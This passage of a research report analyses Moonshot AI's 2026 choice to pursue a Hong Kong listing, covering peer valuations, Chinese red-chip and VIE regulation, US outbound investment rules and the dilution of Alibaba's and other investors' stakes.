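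By then MiniMax had about 352 million shares, judging by the market value in 伊万's (2026) China Fund News article, *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%*. That made the company worth about $7 billion, or roughly 89 times its 2025 revenue, almost the same as Moonshot's ratio of 90 in March. MiniMax's ratio probably overstates what investors were paying, since its sales had presumably grown during 2026.

### What March prices were worth to Moonshot

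The higher a company's valuation, the smaller the stake it has to sell to raise a given sum. To raise $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion, Moonshot would have had to sell a 2.4% stake, compared with 5.3% at $18 billion. If Moonshot's managers thought they could get a valuation like MiniMax's, an IPO would have looked much more attractive than another private round.

Moonshot could not have listed at March prices, because it could not have applied before the end of May. In the months it would have taken to list, MiniMax lost most of its value and Zhipu gained, so Moonshot could not have judged from March prices whether to hurry or wait. Moonshot's ARR implies a value of about $100 billion at MiniMax's March ratio of market value to ARR, and about $18 billion at its December ratio.

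Existing shareholders would have faced an even longer wait. A 1% stake in MiniMax was worth about $400 million in late March, but an early investor subject to the lock-up could not sell any of it until 8 July. By September the stake was worth about $150 million. A 1% stake in Zhipu rose from about $400 million to $660 million over the same period, but an investor subject to a 12-month lock-up could not sell it during that time.

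The better argument for listing was that Moonshot could later raise more money by selling shares when its price was high, without another IPO. On 9 July, two days after its lock-up ended, Knowledge Atlas Technology published a notice of an offer of its shares to institutions in the United States and elsewhere. MiniMax's share count rose by about 38 million between July and December, which suggests it also issued new shares, even as its price fell.

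## How Chinese and American rules narrowed the choice of exchange

Moonshot could in principle have listed in Shanghai or New York instead of Hong Kong. But by March 2026, Chinese regulators had almost stopped clearing companies to list in New York and were telling some companies with offshore parents to reorganise before listing in Hong Kong. American law limited who could invest in a Chinese AI developer, but the limits were the same for all three exchanges.

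### Hong Kong, Shanghai and New York

Hong Kong's main advantage over Shanghai was foreign money. Gordon's *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (2026) explains that mainland exchanges give companies access to domestic investors, especially small ones, while Hong Kong's investors are highly international. New York had more money than either. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion there in 2026, while the largest Hong Kong listing of the year to 23 July, by the Apple supplier Luxshare, raised $3.1 billion.

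Hong Kong, Shanghai and New York all have listing routes that don't require a profit. Hong Kong's ordinary listing rules include a test that a company can pass with a market value of HK$4 billion ($510 million) and revenue of HK$500 million ($64 million) in its latest financial year. A similar test for the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, requires a value of 3 billion yuan (about $440 million) and revenue of 300 million yuan (about $44 million). For the top tier of New York's Nasdaq, the equivalent figures are $850 million and $90 million. All three venues also have routes with lower revenue requirements or none.

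Moonshot's $18 billion valuation was more than 20 times the highest of these value thresholds. It is less certain whether its revenue was high enough, because the tests use audited figures for a past year and Moonshot had published none. A company with MiniMax's 2025 revenue of $79 million would have passed the Hong Kong and Shanghai tests and narrowly missed Nasdaq's. The financial tests therefore gave Moonshot little reason to prefer one exchange over another.

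Moonshot's Cayman parent mattered more, because mainland exchanges rarely list offshore companies, although they can under special conditions. Hong Kong and New York had been listing Cayman companies for decades. One mainland exception is China Resources New Energy, a red chip whose $3.6 billion IPO was a record for the Shenzhen exchange (Zhang, 2026, *Red‑chip listing to make Chinese green power producer Shenzhen’s biggest IPO*). It belongs to a state-owned group, so its listing is weak evidence of how a privately founded company with a VIE would fare.

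A New York listing was barely available. A lawyer told ION Analytics in late March that "the gate (for US listings) is basically locked up for now". CSRC data show that the regulator cleared 55 companies for American listings in 2024 and 12 in 2025, all of them with offshore parents. Zhou (2026) reports in *CSRC reaffirms US listing access, issues first penalty for offshore filing* that it then cleared no companies between 12 December 2025 and 24 April 2026, when it approved a software company. Zhou's sources took the April clearance as a sign that the route remained open. In March, though, there had been no clearances for three months, and Moonshot would have had to plan without knowing when they would resume.

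| | Hong Kong | STAR Market | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investors | Many | Few | Most |
| Value and revenue in one common test | $510 million and $64 million | $440 million and $44 million | $850 million and $90 million |
| Cayman parent | The exchange accepted it, but the CSRC increasingly objected | Possible under special conditions, but rare | The exchanges accepted it, but CSRC clearance was also necessary |
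| Political obstacle in March 2026 | CSRC scrutiny of red chips | Little for a mainland company | No CSRC clearances since December |

According to Gordon, "national champions", companies that dominate their field or replace foreign technology under American export controls, tend to list on the mainland first. The chip designer Moore Threads did so in December 2025, and the AI developer DeepSeek was reportedly planning a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market by July 2026. Large internet companies such as Shein and Xiaohongshu preferred Hong Kong. Moonshot could plausibly have belonged to either group. Zhipu, whose business was closer to Moonshot's, had moved its own IPO to Hong Kong.

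Listing in one city also did not rule out listing in the other. In August 2026 the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, promised support for Hong Kong-listed companies that want to sell shares on the mainland, according to Caixin's *China Backs Hong Kong Firms for Mainland Listings* (2026). Moonshot became interested in Shanghai soon afterward.

### The CSRC's guidance on red chips

Before 31 March 2023, a mainland company needed the CSRC's approval to sell H shares, but a company with an offshore parent, known as a red chip, could usually list abroad without it. New rules that took effect that day put both kinds of listing under one procedure, according to Legal 500's *Hong Kong legal update on the Trial Administrative Measures*. China Daily reported that the CSRC presented this as a relaxation, because companies would now file documents instead of seeking approval. But the rules were stricter for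 red chips, which now had to satisfy a regulator they had previously been able to avoid.

The CSRC proposed its first penalties under these rules in April 2026. The food company Zhong Guo Liang Tou had listed on Nasdaq through a merger without completing the filing. Zhou reports proposed fines of 5.2 million yuan ($762,000) for the company, its executives and its advisers. Nasdaq had suspended the shares within hours of their first trade.

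The 2023 rules still allowed red chips and VIEs, but in practice the CSRC came to treat them as a "policy‑disfavoured exception", according to *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) by the law firm Withers. Much of the pressure came through private guidance to individual companies. A banker told ION Analytics that the CSRC had started telling red chips to restructure in 2025.

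The guidance became public on 17 March 2026, nine days before the Moonshot report. Regulators had "recently discouraged IPO applications" from red chips without banning them, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* (2026). By the next day, the CSRC had confirmed advising some red chips to unwind their structures. An industry memo described by Qi (2026), in *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown*, shows that the CSRC wanted these companies to issue H shares instead.

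The CSRC also told Reuters that it was reviewing whether red-chip structures were necessary and compliant, especially those set up since March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026). This was awkward for Moonshot because Yang co-founded it in early 2023, so its Cayman parent was at best a few weeks older than the March 2023 rules and may well have been younger. In November the CSRC told law firms that red chips established after those rules must move their registration to China before listing abroad.

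### Reasons and objections

The CSRC's stated reasons were that some red chips had "relatively low ownership transparency and higher compliance risks", according to Macau Daily Times' *Beijing tightens the IPO gate to Hong Kong*. The CSRC also said that it had told only a "small number" to dismantle their structures and that it still supported overseas listings.

Three unnamed people gave Reuters a more specific motive, in the story that Khaleej Times carried. They said the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning body, was worried about weak oversight of how red chips used the money they raised. The legal form affects that oversight. A Cayman company that sells shares owns the proceeds and can keep or spend them abroad, whereas the proceeds of an H-share listing belong to a mainland company, whose accounts and foreign-exchange dealings China supervises. The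 explanation is plausible, but it rests on the three sources because the NDRC did not comment.

Lawyers and bankers told ION Analytics that Beijing might have wider aims, such as keeping AI models and data under mainland ownership, slowing capital outflows and discouraging American funds from investing in strategic industries. These are informed guesses, but they fit the timing, since Beijing was also investigating the sale of a Chinese-founded AI company to Meta.

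Bankers objected mainly to the delay and cost. They told Reuters that restructuring could delay an IPO by at least six months and that some companies might abandon their plans. Moving ownership back to the mainland can also create a large tax bill. Macau Daily Times adds that companies could lose weighted voting, in which a founder's shares carry extra votes.

Weighted voting mattered more in March because the Hong Kong exchange proposed looser rules for it on 13 March, according to Latham & Watkins' *Key Regulatory Updates for Hong Kong Listed Companies* (2026). The maximum would rise from 10 votes a share to 20, according to Law.asia. A founder with 5% of the shares would then have 51% of the votes, up from 34%. The exchange also proposed halving the main market-value threshold to HK$20 billion, but Moonshot, valued at about HK$140 billion, was already well above the existing threshold.

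Foreign investors worried more about getting their money out, since H shares could expose them to China's exchange controls and a longer lock-up. Zhou Zhimin, a biotech investor, told Reuters that sudden and opaque changes could damage dollar funds' confidence. Kenny Ng, a strategist at China Everbright Securities International, expected little long-term harm and thought the policy would improve the quality of listed companies.

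Ng's view was more accurate for Hong Kong as a whole. IPOs there raised HK$404 billion in the first ten months of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. The bankers were right about red chips, very few of which got through. Even so, the law firm King & Wood Mallesons advised AI companies on 1 April not to rush to dismantle their offshore structures, according to Caixin. A company that moved too early would pay the full cost of restructuring and might later find that the CSRC would have accepted its old structure.

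### How many red chips got through

Published counts of clearances range from one to 50, mostly because they cover different companies and periods.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caixin | VIE companies among 470 filings | March 2023 to 17 April 2026 | 28 |
| GMT8 Press | Red chips and VIEs cleared | 1 January to 18 March 2026 | 1, compared with 21 a year earlier |
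| Withers | Red chips cleared for Hong Kong | First quarter of 2026 | 1, compared with about 20 a year earlier |
| ION Analytics | Companies with offshore parents cleared for Hong Kong | 2025 | 29 |
| AsiaOne | Red chips cleared for Hong Kong | 2026, to 21 November | 6, compared with 50 in 2025 |

Caixin's figure of 28 covers only VIEs, over three years. The much steeper fall, from about 20 clearances to one, covers red chips in the broad sense, over one quarter. Both counts include the design-software maker Manycore, which the CSRC cleared on 12 February. Caixin lists it as a VIE, and GMT8 Press (2026), using its Chinese name Qunhe, lists it as the only red chip cleared by mid-March.

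The 21 clearances in early 2025 probably include some for New York, because otherwise the CSRC would have cleared only eight more offshore companies for Hong Kong in the rest of that year. Excluding the New York clearances would make the fall a little less steep, but it would still be very large, since the count for early 2026 was one.

Chinese clearances for companies with offshore parents to list in Hong Kong fell by about 80%, from 29 in all of 2025 to six in almost eleven months. AsiaOne's comparison of six with 50 is misleading because the 50 covers all foreign and offshore exchanges. According to CSRC data in ION Analytics, it includes 12 clearances for the United States, seven for Taiwan and two for Singapore, as well as the 29 for Hong Kong. AsiaOne's own article says that such companies received about one-fifth of the 131 Hong Kong clearances in 2025, or roughly 26.

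A lack of applicants did not cause the fall. Of the 186 companies that applied to the Hong Kong exchange between January and 18 March 2026, about 27 were red chips and 154 were H-share companies, according to GMT8 Press. In late March, Moonshot's advisers would therefore have seen many red chips in the queue but only one recent clearance.

A few such companies were later cleared. In June the CSRC cleared Momenta, a self-driving technology company with a Cayman parent, more than four months after it had last cleared a company with a similar structure. Shein followed in July (Zhang, 2026, *China’s securities regulator clears Shein's Hong Kong IPO*). Withers had suggested in May that companies with real operations or ownership abroad stood a better chance. That description fits Shein, which sells clothes around the world, better than it fits Moonshot, a chatbot developer in Beijing.

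### MiniMax and Zhipu

MiniMax's Cayman parent controlled its mainland business through a VIE, according to Caixin, while Zhipu had listed as a mainland company. Investors welcomed both companies, so in January a Cayman parent did not seem a handicap.

But by March, MiniMax was a poor precedent for Moonshot, despite their similar structures. GMT8 Press counts Manycore as the only red chip cleared in 2026, so MiniMax must have been cleared before then. MiniMax also predates the 2023 rules, so it was not among the younger companies that the CSRC had singled out. Moonshot was a newer company and would face the regulator later.

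Zhipu's route avoided the dispute over offshore parents but made it harder for its early investors to sell their shares. Holders of unlisted shares in a mainland company must convert them into listed shares before selling them in Hong Kong. Norton Rose Fulbright's *CSRC's new requirements for overseas listings by PRC domestic companies* notes that this conversion requires a separate CSRC procedure. The conversion requirement is why half of Zhipu's shares were still unlisted after its IPO. Moonshot's investors could expect similar restrictions if the company followed Zhipu.

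### Manus and American money in Moonshot

Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, raised $75 million in spring 2025 in a round led by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. After critics in the United States objected to American money going to a Chinese competitor, Manus cut back its Chinese offices and moved its headquarters and senior researchers to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company for about $2 billion.

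China's commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus on 8 January 2026. On 25 March, the day before the Moonshot report, a news outlet reported that the authorities had restricted Manus's two co-founders from travelling abroad, according to ION Analytics. On 27 April, the NDRC office that reviews foreign investments for security risks ordered the purchase undone. By August, Manus had cancelled the deal and was returning to independent operation, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

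In March, Moonshot could see that being based in Singapore had not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach, though it could not have known the outcome. Registration in the Cayman Islands was unlikely to protect Moonshot any better, because its founder, staff and computers were in China.

Despite the alarm it caused, the Manus order did not in itself stop foreigners from buying listed shares. The order was based on the 2021 security-review measures. According to Withers, these require a filing in technology sectors when a foreign investor would own more than half of a company or gain significant influence over its decisions. Meta was buying all of Manus, but a fund that bought 1% of Moonshot in an IPO would not own a majority and would not normally gain that kind of influence.

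A second measure might have affected the listing. Withers mentions news reports that Beijing had moved to require government approval before major technology companies, including Moonshot and ByteDance, accepted any American capital. If the requirement covered shares sold in an IPO, Moonshot would have needed permission to sell to American funds, or would have had to exclude them. The reports appeared after the Manus controversy began, and Withers does not quote the requirement. It is unclear whether it was a written rule or informal guidance, or whether it covered more than private funding rounds.

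### What the American rule allows in a Hong Kong IPO

Since 2 January 2025, the US Treasury's outbound investment rule has banned some American investments in Chinese AI and required investors to report others. It applies to American citizens, residents and companies, including the companies' foreign branches. American parent companies must also ensure that the foreign companies they control comply, so Goldman could not avoid the rule by working through a Hong Kong subsidiary.

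For general-purpose AI, the U.S. rules depend mainly on how much computing was used in training. Americans may not invest in the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and must report an investment if the model was trained with more than 10^23, according to Wolber and Bhavsar (2026), in *Navigating the U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program*. The limits are stricter for some uses, such as military ones.

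Moonshot's K2.5 probably fell between the two thresholds. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per token for each parameter in use. K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. Doubling this to account for K2, the earlier model it was built on, still gives a total below 10^25. K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters and may have exceeded that threshold.

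On this estimate, an American fund could have joined Moonshot's private round in March if it reported the investment within 30 days. If Moonshot had already developed a model above the higher threshold, the fund could not have joined. The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

However, the rule's text, in U.S. Treasury's *Excepted transaction*, exempts investments in any security publicly traded on an exchange "in any jurisdiction". This includes Hong Kong and Shanghai as well as New York, and the exemption applies even to developers above the higher threshold. An American fund could therefore buy Moonshot shares on the Hong Kong exchange without reporting the purchase.

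The fund loses the exemption if it gets rights beyond "standard minority shareholder protections". These protections include the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution. The Treasury also accepts a right to nominate directors if all comparable small shareholders have it, but not a right to appoint them.

Investors in an IPO agree to buy shares before they begin trading. The Treasury addressed this timing problem on 23 December 2025, about two weeks before MiniMax listed. Debevoise's *The Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) explains that an American may sign a binding agreement before the IPO as long as the shares are publicly traded when the investor acquires them. Receiving the shares even shortly before trading begins may still count as a restricted investment.

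Wolber and Bhavsar report that practitioners generally believe cornerstone investments also qualify, but they advise checking exactly when ownership passes. In Hong Kong, the gap between the transfer of ownership and the start of trading should be short. MiniMax's banks could still cancel its offering at 8 a.m. on the day trading began, so buyers could not have been sure of their shares until shortly before the market opened.

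The rule lets American banks do most of the work on an IPO. They may advise the company, prepare documents and find buyers, because none of this involves acquiring shares. A bank that buys shares before they trade, to resell them or support the offering, is making a restricted investment. Goldman could therefore have acted as a sponsor or overall coordinator for Moonshot, but it would have needed to arrange any underwriting so that it took unsold shares only after trading began. Goldman and Morgan Stanley both worked on MiniMax's IPO, so they evidently considered such an arrangement workable.

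Moonshot could not rely on these terms indefinitely. In December 2025 Congress wrote parts of the programme into law (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The new law takes effect only when the Treasury issues regulations, due by 13 March 2027 (Skadden, *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, 2026). On 22 October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an update with unusually broad prohibitions (Rhodium Group, *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*). Under American law, however, an IPO was still an easier way for Moonshot to take American money in March than another private round.

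### Foreign capital or Beijing's supervision

Moonshot may have been interested in Hong Kong because it wanted foreign capital. The Next Web instead calls the decision to list there rather than in New York "an explicit choice to anchor the company's capital base" where the Chinese government can directly regulate it.

The comparison with New York is weak evidence for The Next Web's view. The CSRC was not clearing any companies to list in New York in March, so Moonshot would have had to look elsewhere regardless of its view of Chinese supervision. A Hong Kong listing also does not by itself give Beijing much more control over a company. Lawyers and bankers told ION Analytics that regulators cared less about where a company listed than about oversight, which they get mainly when the listed company is registered on the mainland. MiniMax, for example, trades in Hong Kong but is still incorporated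 in the Cayman Islands.

A wish to raise foreign capital explains Moonshot's preference for Hong Kong better than a wish to satisfy Beijing, which would have made Shanghai the more obvious choice. It also fits The Next Web's report that Moonshot sought an exemption for its offshore structure before agreeing to dismantle it. Beijing's wish for supervision better explains why New York was closed and why Moonshot came under pressure to become a mainland company.

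Evidence from before the March talks would test this account best. If Moonshot had asked its advisers about New York and dropped the idea only because the CSRC would not clear it, The Next Web's description of an "explicit choice" would be wrong. A record of officials steering the company to Hong Kong would support the account. A prospectus could also help by showing how much of the offering Moonshot reserved for foreign funds and whether it meant to spend the proceeds abroad.

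## What ownership records show about the five investors

Moonshot's existing shareholders had a financial interest in where the company listed and in which legal form. Of the five best known (Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Xiaohongshu and 5Y Capital), only Alibaba has published the size of its holding, and that figure dates from March 2024. None of the reports of the March 2026 talks describes any of the five as starting, joining or directing the talks.

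### Funding rounds to May 2026

Moonshot raised money at least five times between February 2024 and May 2026. The amounts and valuations below come from Sacra for the first three rounds and from iAfrica, a news site that relayed TechCrunch's reporting, for the last two.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Leader | Other investors named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | Alibaba | HongShan, Meituan, Xiaohongshu |
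| Mid-2024 | $300 million | about $3.3 billion | Not given | Tencent, Gaorong Capital |
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion | IDG Capital | Alibaba, Tencent |
| Early 2026 | $700 million | $10 billion | Not given | Not given |
| May 2026 | about $2 billion | $20 billion | Long-Z Investments (Meituan) | Tsing Ventures, China Mobile, CPE |

Press reports in February 2024 named HongShan, Meituan and Xiaohongshu as investors alongside Alibaba. The mid-2024 row combines two accounts. Pandaily's *Alibaba Reveals Investment Details in Moonshot AI* (2024) relayed a late-May report that Tencent and Gaorong were joining a round at a $3 billion valuation, while Sacra lists a $300 million round at about $3.3 billion. The $300 million raised accounts for the difference, so these are probably the pre-money and post-money valuations of one round.

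News of the May 2026 round came from HF Capital, a financial adviser to some of the investors, according to The Edge Singapore. Long-Z, Meituan's venture capital arm, confirmed that it had taken part, and Moonshot did not respond. Song's *Moonshot AI raises $2 billion at valuation above $20 billion* describes the round as the company's largest since its founding. But Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) cites people who said Moonshot was still "on the verge of closing" it on 8 June. Investors had apparently agreed to the round in May, but Moonshot may not yet have received all the money.

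The table has no row for the funding that Bloomberg's sources described in March, up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion, because those talks probably led to the May round. Bloomberg specified in June that the $20 billion valuation was post-money, so the valuation before the $2 billion of new money was $18 billion, the same figure as in March. If the March figure was also pre-money, the investors doubled the size of the round without changing the valuation.

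Moonshot's ARR was just over $100 million at the start of March, according to The Standard's *China AI startup Moonshot AI hits US20 bln valuation*, and passed $200 million in April. An unchanged price is easier to explain if the investors agreed on it before most of that growth than if they negotiated a new round afterwards.

Bloomberg described the fundraising that Moonshot was starting in June as its third in six months. If the early-2026 and Meituan-led rounds were the first two, there was no separate round at $18 billion.

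iAfrica, however, reports that Moonshot raised $3.9 billion in the six months to May, while the last three rounds in the table total only $3.2 billion. The $700 million difference could be a separate investment made in the spring. But the early-2026 round was also exactly $700 million, so someone may have counted it twice.

### Alibaba's 36%

Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) states that in the year to March 2024, Alibaba paid about $800 million for preferred stock that gave it about 36% of "Moonshot AI Ltd". Alibaba first disclosed these figures in May 2024. The 2026 report, dated 20 May, gives no later stake, so the 36% figure was already two years old when the report came out.

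Alibaba's purchase of 36% of Moonshot for $800 million in 2024 implies a valuation of about $2.2 billion, below the $2.5 billion reported for the February round. Alibaba describes the $800 million as a total, so it may have bought shares more than once that year at different prices.

Each later round reduced the percentage held by anyone who did not take part. The following calculation assumes that a 36% holder buys and sells nothing after March 2024, that Moonshot issues shares only to the investors in each round, and that all the valuations are post-money. The mid-2024 investors put $300 million into a company worth $3.3 billion afterwards, so they own 9.1% of it. The older shareholders keep the other 90.9%, which reduces the 36% stake to 32.7%.

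| Round | Share of the company sold | 36% holder's stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 9.1% | 32.7% |
| December 2025 | 11.6% | 28.9% |
| Early 2026 | 7.0% | 26.9% |
| May 2026 | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The holder's share of the company falls by about a third, but the stake becomes much more valuable. At the May valuation, 24.2% is worth about $4.8 billion on paper, six times what Alibaba paid. If the first three valuations were pre-money, the final stake would be only slightly higher, at 24.9%. New shares for employees would lower the stake, possibly by more than that difference.

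The table does not give Alibaba's actual stake, because Alibaba invested again. Sacra lists it as a participant in the December 2025 round but gives no amount. IDG provided $150 million of the round's $500 million, leaving at most $350 million for Alibaba, Tencent and the other investors. Alibaba would have needed to invest about $164 million to keep its stake at 32.7%. If it had provided all $350 million, its stake would have risen to about 37%.

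To own 36% after the May 2026 round, Alibaba would have needed to buy 36% of the new shares in all four later rounds, at a cost of nearly $1.3 billion. The accounts of the May round don't name Alibaba as an investor, so its stake was probably below 36% by then, perhaps between a quarter and a third.

Alibaba's accounts do not narrow this down much further. Alibaba carries the stake at cost and changes the figure only if the investment loses value or someone pays a new price for similar Moonshot shares. The holder in the example would have gained about $1.6 billion in the year to March 2026 from the rise in Moonshot's valuation to $10 billion. That year, Alibaba recorded upward adjustments of 39.4 billion yuan ($5.7 billion) across all the private companies it values this way, almost five times as much as the year before. Moonshot may well have contributed a large part, but Alibaba does not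 break down the total.

A company with a large minority stake in another company normally reports its portion of that company's profit or loss. Alibaba does this when it has significant influence and holds ordinary shares, or shares with substantially similar risks and rewards. It does not do this for Moonshot, despite having bought 36%, most likely because its preferred shares carry protections that ordinary shares lack. The note does not list those protections.

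### Alibaba as a competitor

Alibaba also competes directly with Moonshot. It develops the Qwen models and in November 2025 launched the Qwen app, a general-purpose assistant much like Kimi. Its sales and marketing costs rose 70% to 245 billion yuan ($35.5 billion) in the year to March 2026, an increase Alibaba attributes partly to recruiting users for the app. Most of that money probably went on its shopping businesses, but even a small part would far exceed Moonshot's ARR.

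Alibaba could still benefit from Moonshot's success, because its stake would become more valuable and its cloud division could sell computing power to a growing AI developer. The division's revenue rose 34% that year to 158 billion yuan ($22.9 billion), and AI products made up 30% of its sales to outside customers in the final quarter.

Alibaba had no urgent need to sell its Moonshot shares, so it could wait for a good price or keep the stake for strategic reasons. Heavy spending on data centres and fast delivery turned its free cash flow from a surplus of 73.9 billion yuan into a deficit of 46.6 billion ($6.8 billion), but it still held about $72.5 billion in cash and other liquid investments in March 2026.

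### The other four investors

**Tencent** first invested in mid-2024, if the report that Pandaily relayed was right, and invested again in December 2025. It has not published the size of its stake. The new investors in the mid-2024 round together bought about 9% of Moonshot, so Tencent's initial share was smaller. Like Alibaba, Tencent has its own models (Hunyuan) and chatbot (Yuanbao).

Tencent also backs StepFun, a Shanghai AI developer that was preparing its own Hong Kong listing. Caixin reports that StepFun turned its main Shanghai company into a joint-stock company on 3 April, the usual preparation for selling H shares. Tencent had a financial interest in two developers that would seek money from the same investors. It could also watch StepFun move onshore before Moonshot had decided whether to do so.

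**Meituan** was among the investors named in February 2024. Its investment arm, Long-Z, provided $200 million of the May 2026 round, according to The Standard, a tenth of the new money, for about 1% of Moonshot. A lead investor usually negotiates the terms for the others, so Meituan may have had more say over the round than its contribution suggests. If the March funding talks did become this round, Meituan may have been negotiating with Moonshot at about the same time as the bankers. Nobody has reported that the two sets of talks were connected.

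Long-Z's confirmation also makes Meituan's part in the May round better documented than most of the others' investments. The size of Meituan's earlier holding is not public. Meituan develops its LongCat AI models mainly to support its delivery and local-services business, and it has less reason than Alibaba or Tencent to see Kimi as a threat.

**Xiaohongshu** appears in both the 2024 press reports and Caixin's later list of offshore investors, but neither gives an amount. It is a private company and publishes no accounts comparable to Alibaba's. Its main business is a social network that earns money from advertising, though it has also released its own language model.

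Moonshot has advertised on Xiaohongshu. Pandaily found in May 2024 that searches for Kimi on Xiaohongshu and two video platforms brought up many Moonshot advertisements. It also relayed estimates that Moonshot was spending 12 to 13 yuan to win each new user, or at least 200,000 yuan ($28,000) a day. Xiaohongshu's share of that spending was probably too small to explain its investment in Moonshot, but the advertising gave the two companies a commercial relationship.

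**5Y Capital** is the least documented of the five. Sacra and Bloomberg both call it a backer, but neither gives a date, an amount or a percentage. It is a venture capital firm with no chatbot of its own to protect, though Caixin also lists it as a shareholder in StepFun. Venture funds normally have to return money to their own investors after about ten years, so 5Y has a stronger reason than the four operating companies to care about when it can sell its shares.

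### Why Yang appears to own 79%

Yang holds 78.968% of Moonshot's mainland company. Alibaba's 36% must be a share of a different company, because the two stakes would otherwise add up to about 115%.

In the imaginary Lantern's VIE, the mainland company register entry for Lantern Beijing would show the founder's name but not the dollar fund's, because the fund holds shares in Lantern Cayman. Moonshot seems to work the same way. Alibaba holds preferred stock in Moonshot AI Ltd, probably the Cayman parent, not in the Beijing company that provides Kimi.

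The offshore investors put in at least $2.2 billion through special-purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to hold an investment. By comparison, the four rounds completed before Caixin's article totaled $2.5 billion.

The $2.2 billion and 78.968% figures appear in an AI-generated digest that Caixin publishes alongside the article and labels "for reference only". The digest gives no source for the ownership figure. Its three decimal places suggest that it came from an entry in the mainland register, but a copy of the entry would be better evidence.

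Yang's 79% stake is also a poor guide to how much he would gain from an IPO. A VIE's contracts pass its profits offshore, so his real interest depends on how many offshore shares he holds. The Cayman Islands do not require companies to publish their shareholder lists, and Moonshot has not disclosed Yang's offshore holding.

The dilution example gives a rough upper limit for Yang's stake. If Alibaba owned 36% in March 2024, everyone else owned 64%, which the four later rounds would have reduced to 43%. Yang shares this 43% with his co-founders, employees and the other early investors. Unless he bought shares in the later rounds, his real stake in May 2026 was at most 43%, little more than half the mainland figure.

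To move onshore, Moonshot would have to combine the two sets of owners in the mainland company. The offshore investors would exchange their Cayman shares for shares in that company, and Yang's registered percentage would fall close to his actual stake.

### What a listing and a move onshore would change

Before an IPO, a shareholder that wants cash has to find a private buyer and negotiate a price. Afterwards it can sell on the exchange, but Alibaba could not have sold a 24% stake in Moonshot quickly without driving down the price. At the May valuation, a stake of that size was worth about $4.8 billion, more than three times the value of all the Zhipu shares that were free to trade in March.

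A listing could also change Alibaba's accounts before Alibaba sold any shares. Its preferred shares in Moonshot would normally become ordinary shares. If it still had significant influence over Moonshot, it would generally have to report its portion of Moonshot's profits or losses. Otherwise it would value the stake at the market price and count every rise and fall in its own profit. It would use the full market price even during a lock-up, because the accounting rules it adopted in 2024 don't allow a discount for contractual restrictions on selling. In March 2026 it already held 41.8 billion yuan ($6.1 billion) of listed shares that it could not yet sell.

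In return, the investors would have to give up any redemption (buy-back) rights before Moonshot applied to list, when an IPO would still be far from certain. An investor would want a promise that its right would return if the application failed. According to Caixin's digest, Moonshot would have to renegotiate redemptions, exits and options if it dismantled the VIE, but the terms of the existing agreements are not public.

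Moving onshore would also delay the investors' first sale of shares. Caixin estimates that dismantling a VIE can delay an IPO by six to 12 months. Early investors in a mainland company may also face a longer lock-up, but the CSRC has cleared mainland companies faster than VIEs.

If the listing comes soon after clearance, these delays give a rough estimate of how long an investor would wait to sell. With the VIE, the wait would be about 22 months (475 days for the CSRC and six months of lock-up). With a mainland company, it would be between 24 and 32 months (the restructuring, 190 to 252 days for the CSRC and 12 months of lock-up). The mainland route is only two to 11 months slower, and the VIE estimate assumes that the CSRC would clear the listing. That was doubtful by spring 2026, because the regulator's guidance was least favourable to companies set up after March 2023, and Pandaily dates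 Moonshot's founding to April of that year.

Currency controls could complicate the sale of shares after a move onshore, but they would make less difference to dividends, which come from mainland companies with or without a Cayman parent. Even under a Cayman parent, mainland companies may pay dividends only out of retained earnings, after setting aside part of their profits as reserves, and foreign shareholders generally pay a tax of 5% to 10% on those dividends, as Alibaba explains about its own subsidiaries.

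These changes would suit some shareholders better than others. A dollar fund would get its money later and with more paperwork. A state-owned company such as China Mobile, which joined Moonshot's May round, might prefer the onshore structure because state shareholders need special approvals to invest abroad. Caixin gives this as one reason StepFun's VIE had become awkward. The Financial Times' *Chinese companies rush to dismantle ‘red-chip’ structures* names StepFun among the companies that hurried to change their structures before listing overseas.

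Moonshot could not impose the exchange of shares on its own, because investors normally have to agree to give up one company's shares, and the rights attached to them, for another's. Moonshot told shareholders of the plan in a May email, according to CnTechPost, but that did not amount to their consent, and a shareholder resolution followed only in July. A holder as large as Alibaba may have been able to block the change, depending on voting rules that neither company has published.

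### The dispute with earlier investors

In November 2024, a different group of five investors, including GSR Ventures, began arbitration in Hong Kong against Yang and another Moonshot co-founder, Zhang Yutao, according to Chinese press reports at the time. These investors had backed Recurrent AI, a company Yang co-founded before Moonshot. They alleged that Yang and Zhang had started Moonshot and raised money for it without first getting the necessary waivers from Recurrent AI's investors.

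The five withdrew the case later that month, so the arbitrators never ruled on whether the claim was justified. The claim could still have mattered for an IPO, because sponsors have to check whether anyone else might have a claim to a company's shares. The banks preparing a Moonshot listing would have wanted written confirmation that the five had given it up for good.

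## What Moonshot did after the report

Moonshot applied to list in Hong Kong at the start of September 2026, according to press reports, a little over five months after Bloomberg's story about CICC and Goldman Sachs. If those reports are accurate, Bloomberg's sources were right in March that the company was interested in a Hong Kong IPO. The application is weaker evidence of the March talks, because Moonshot could have first met both banks in April or May.

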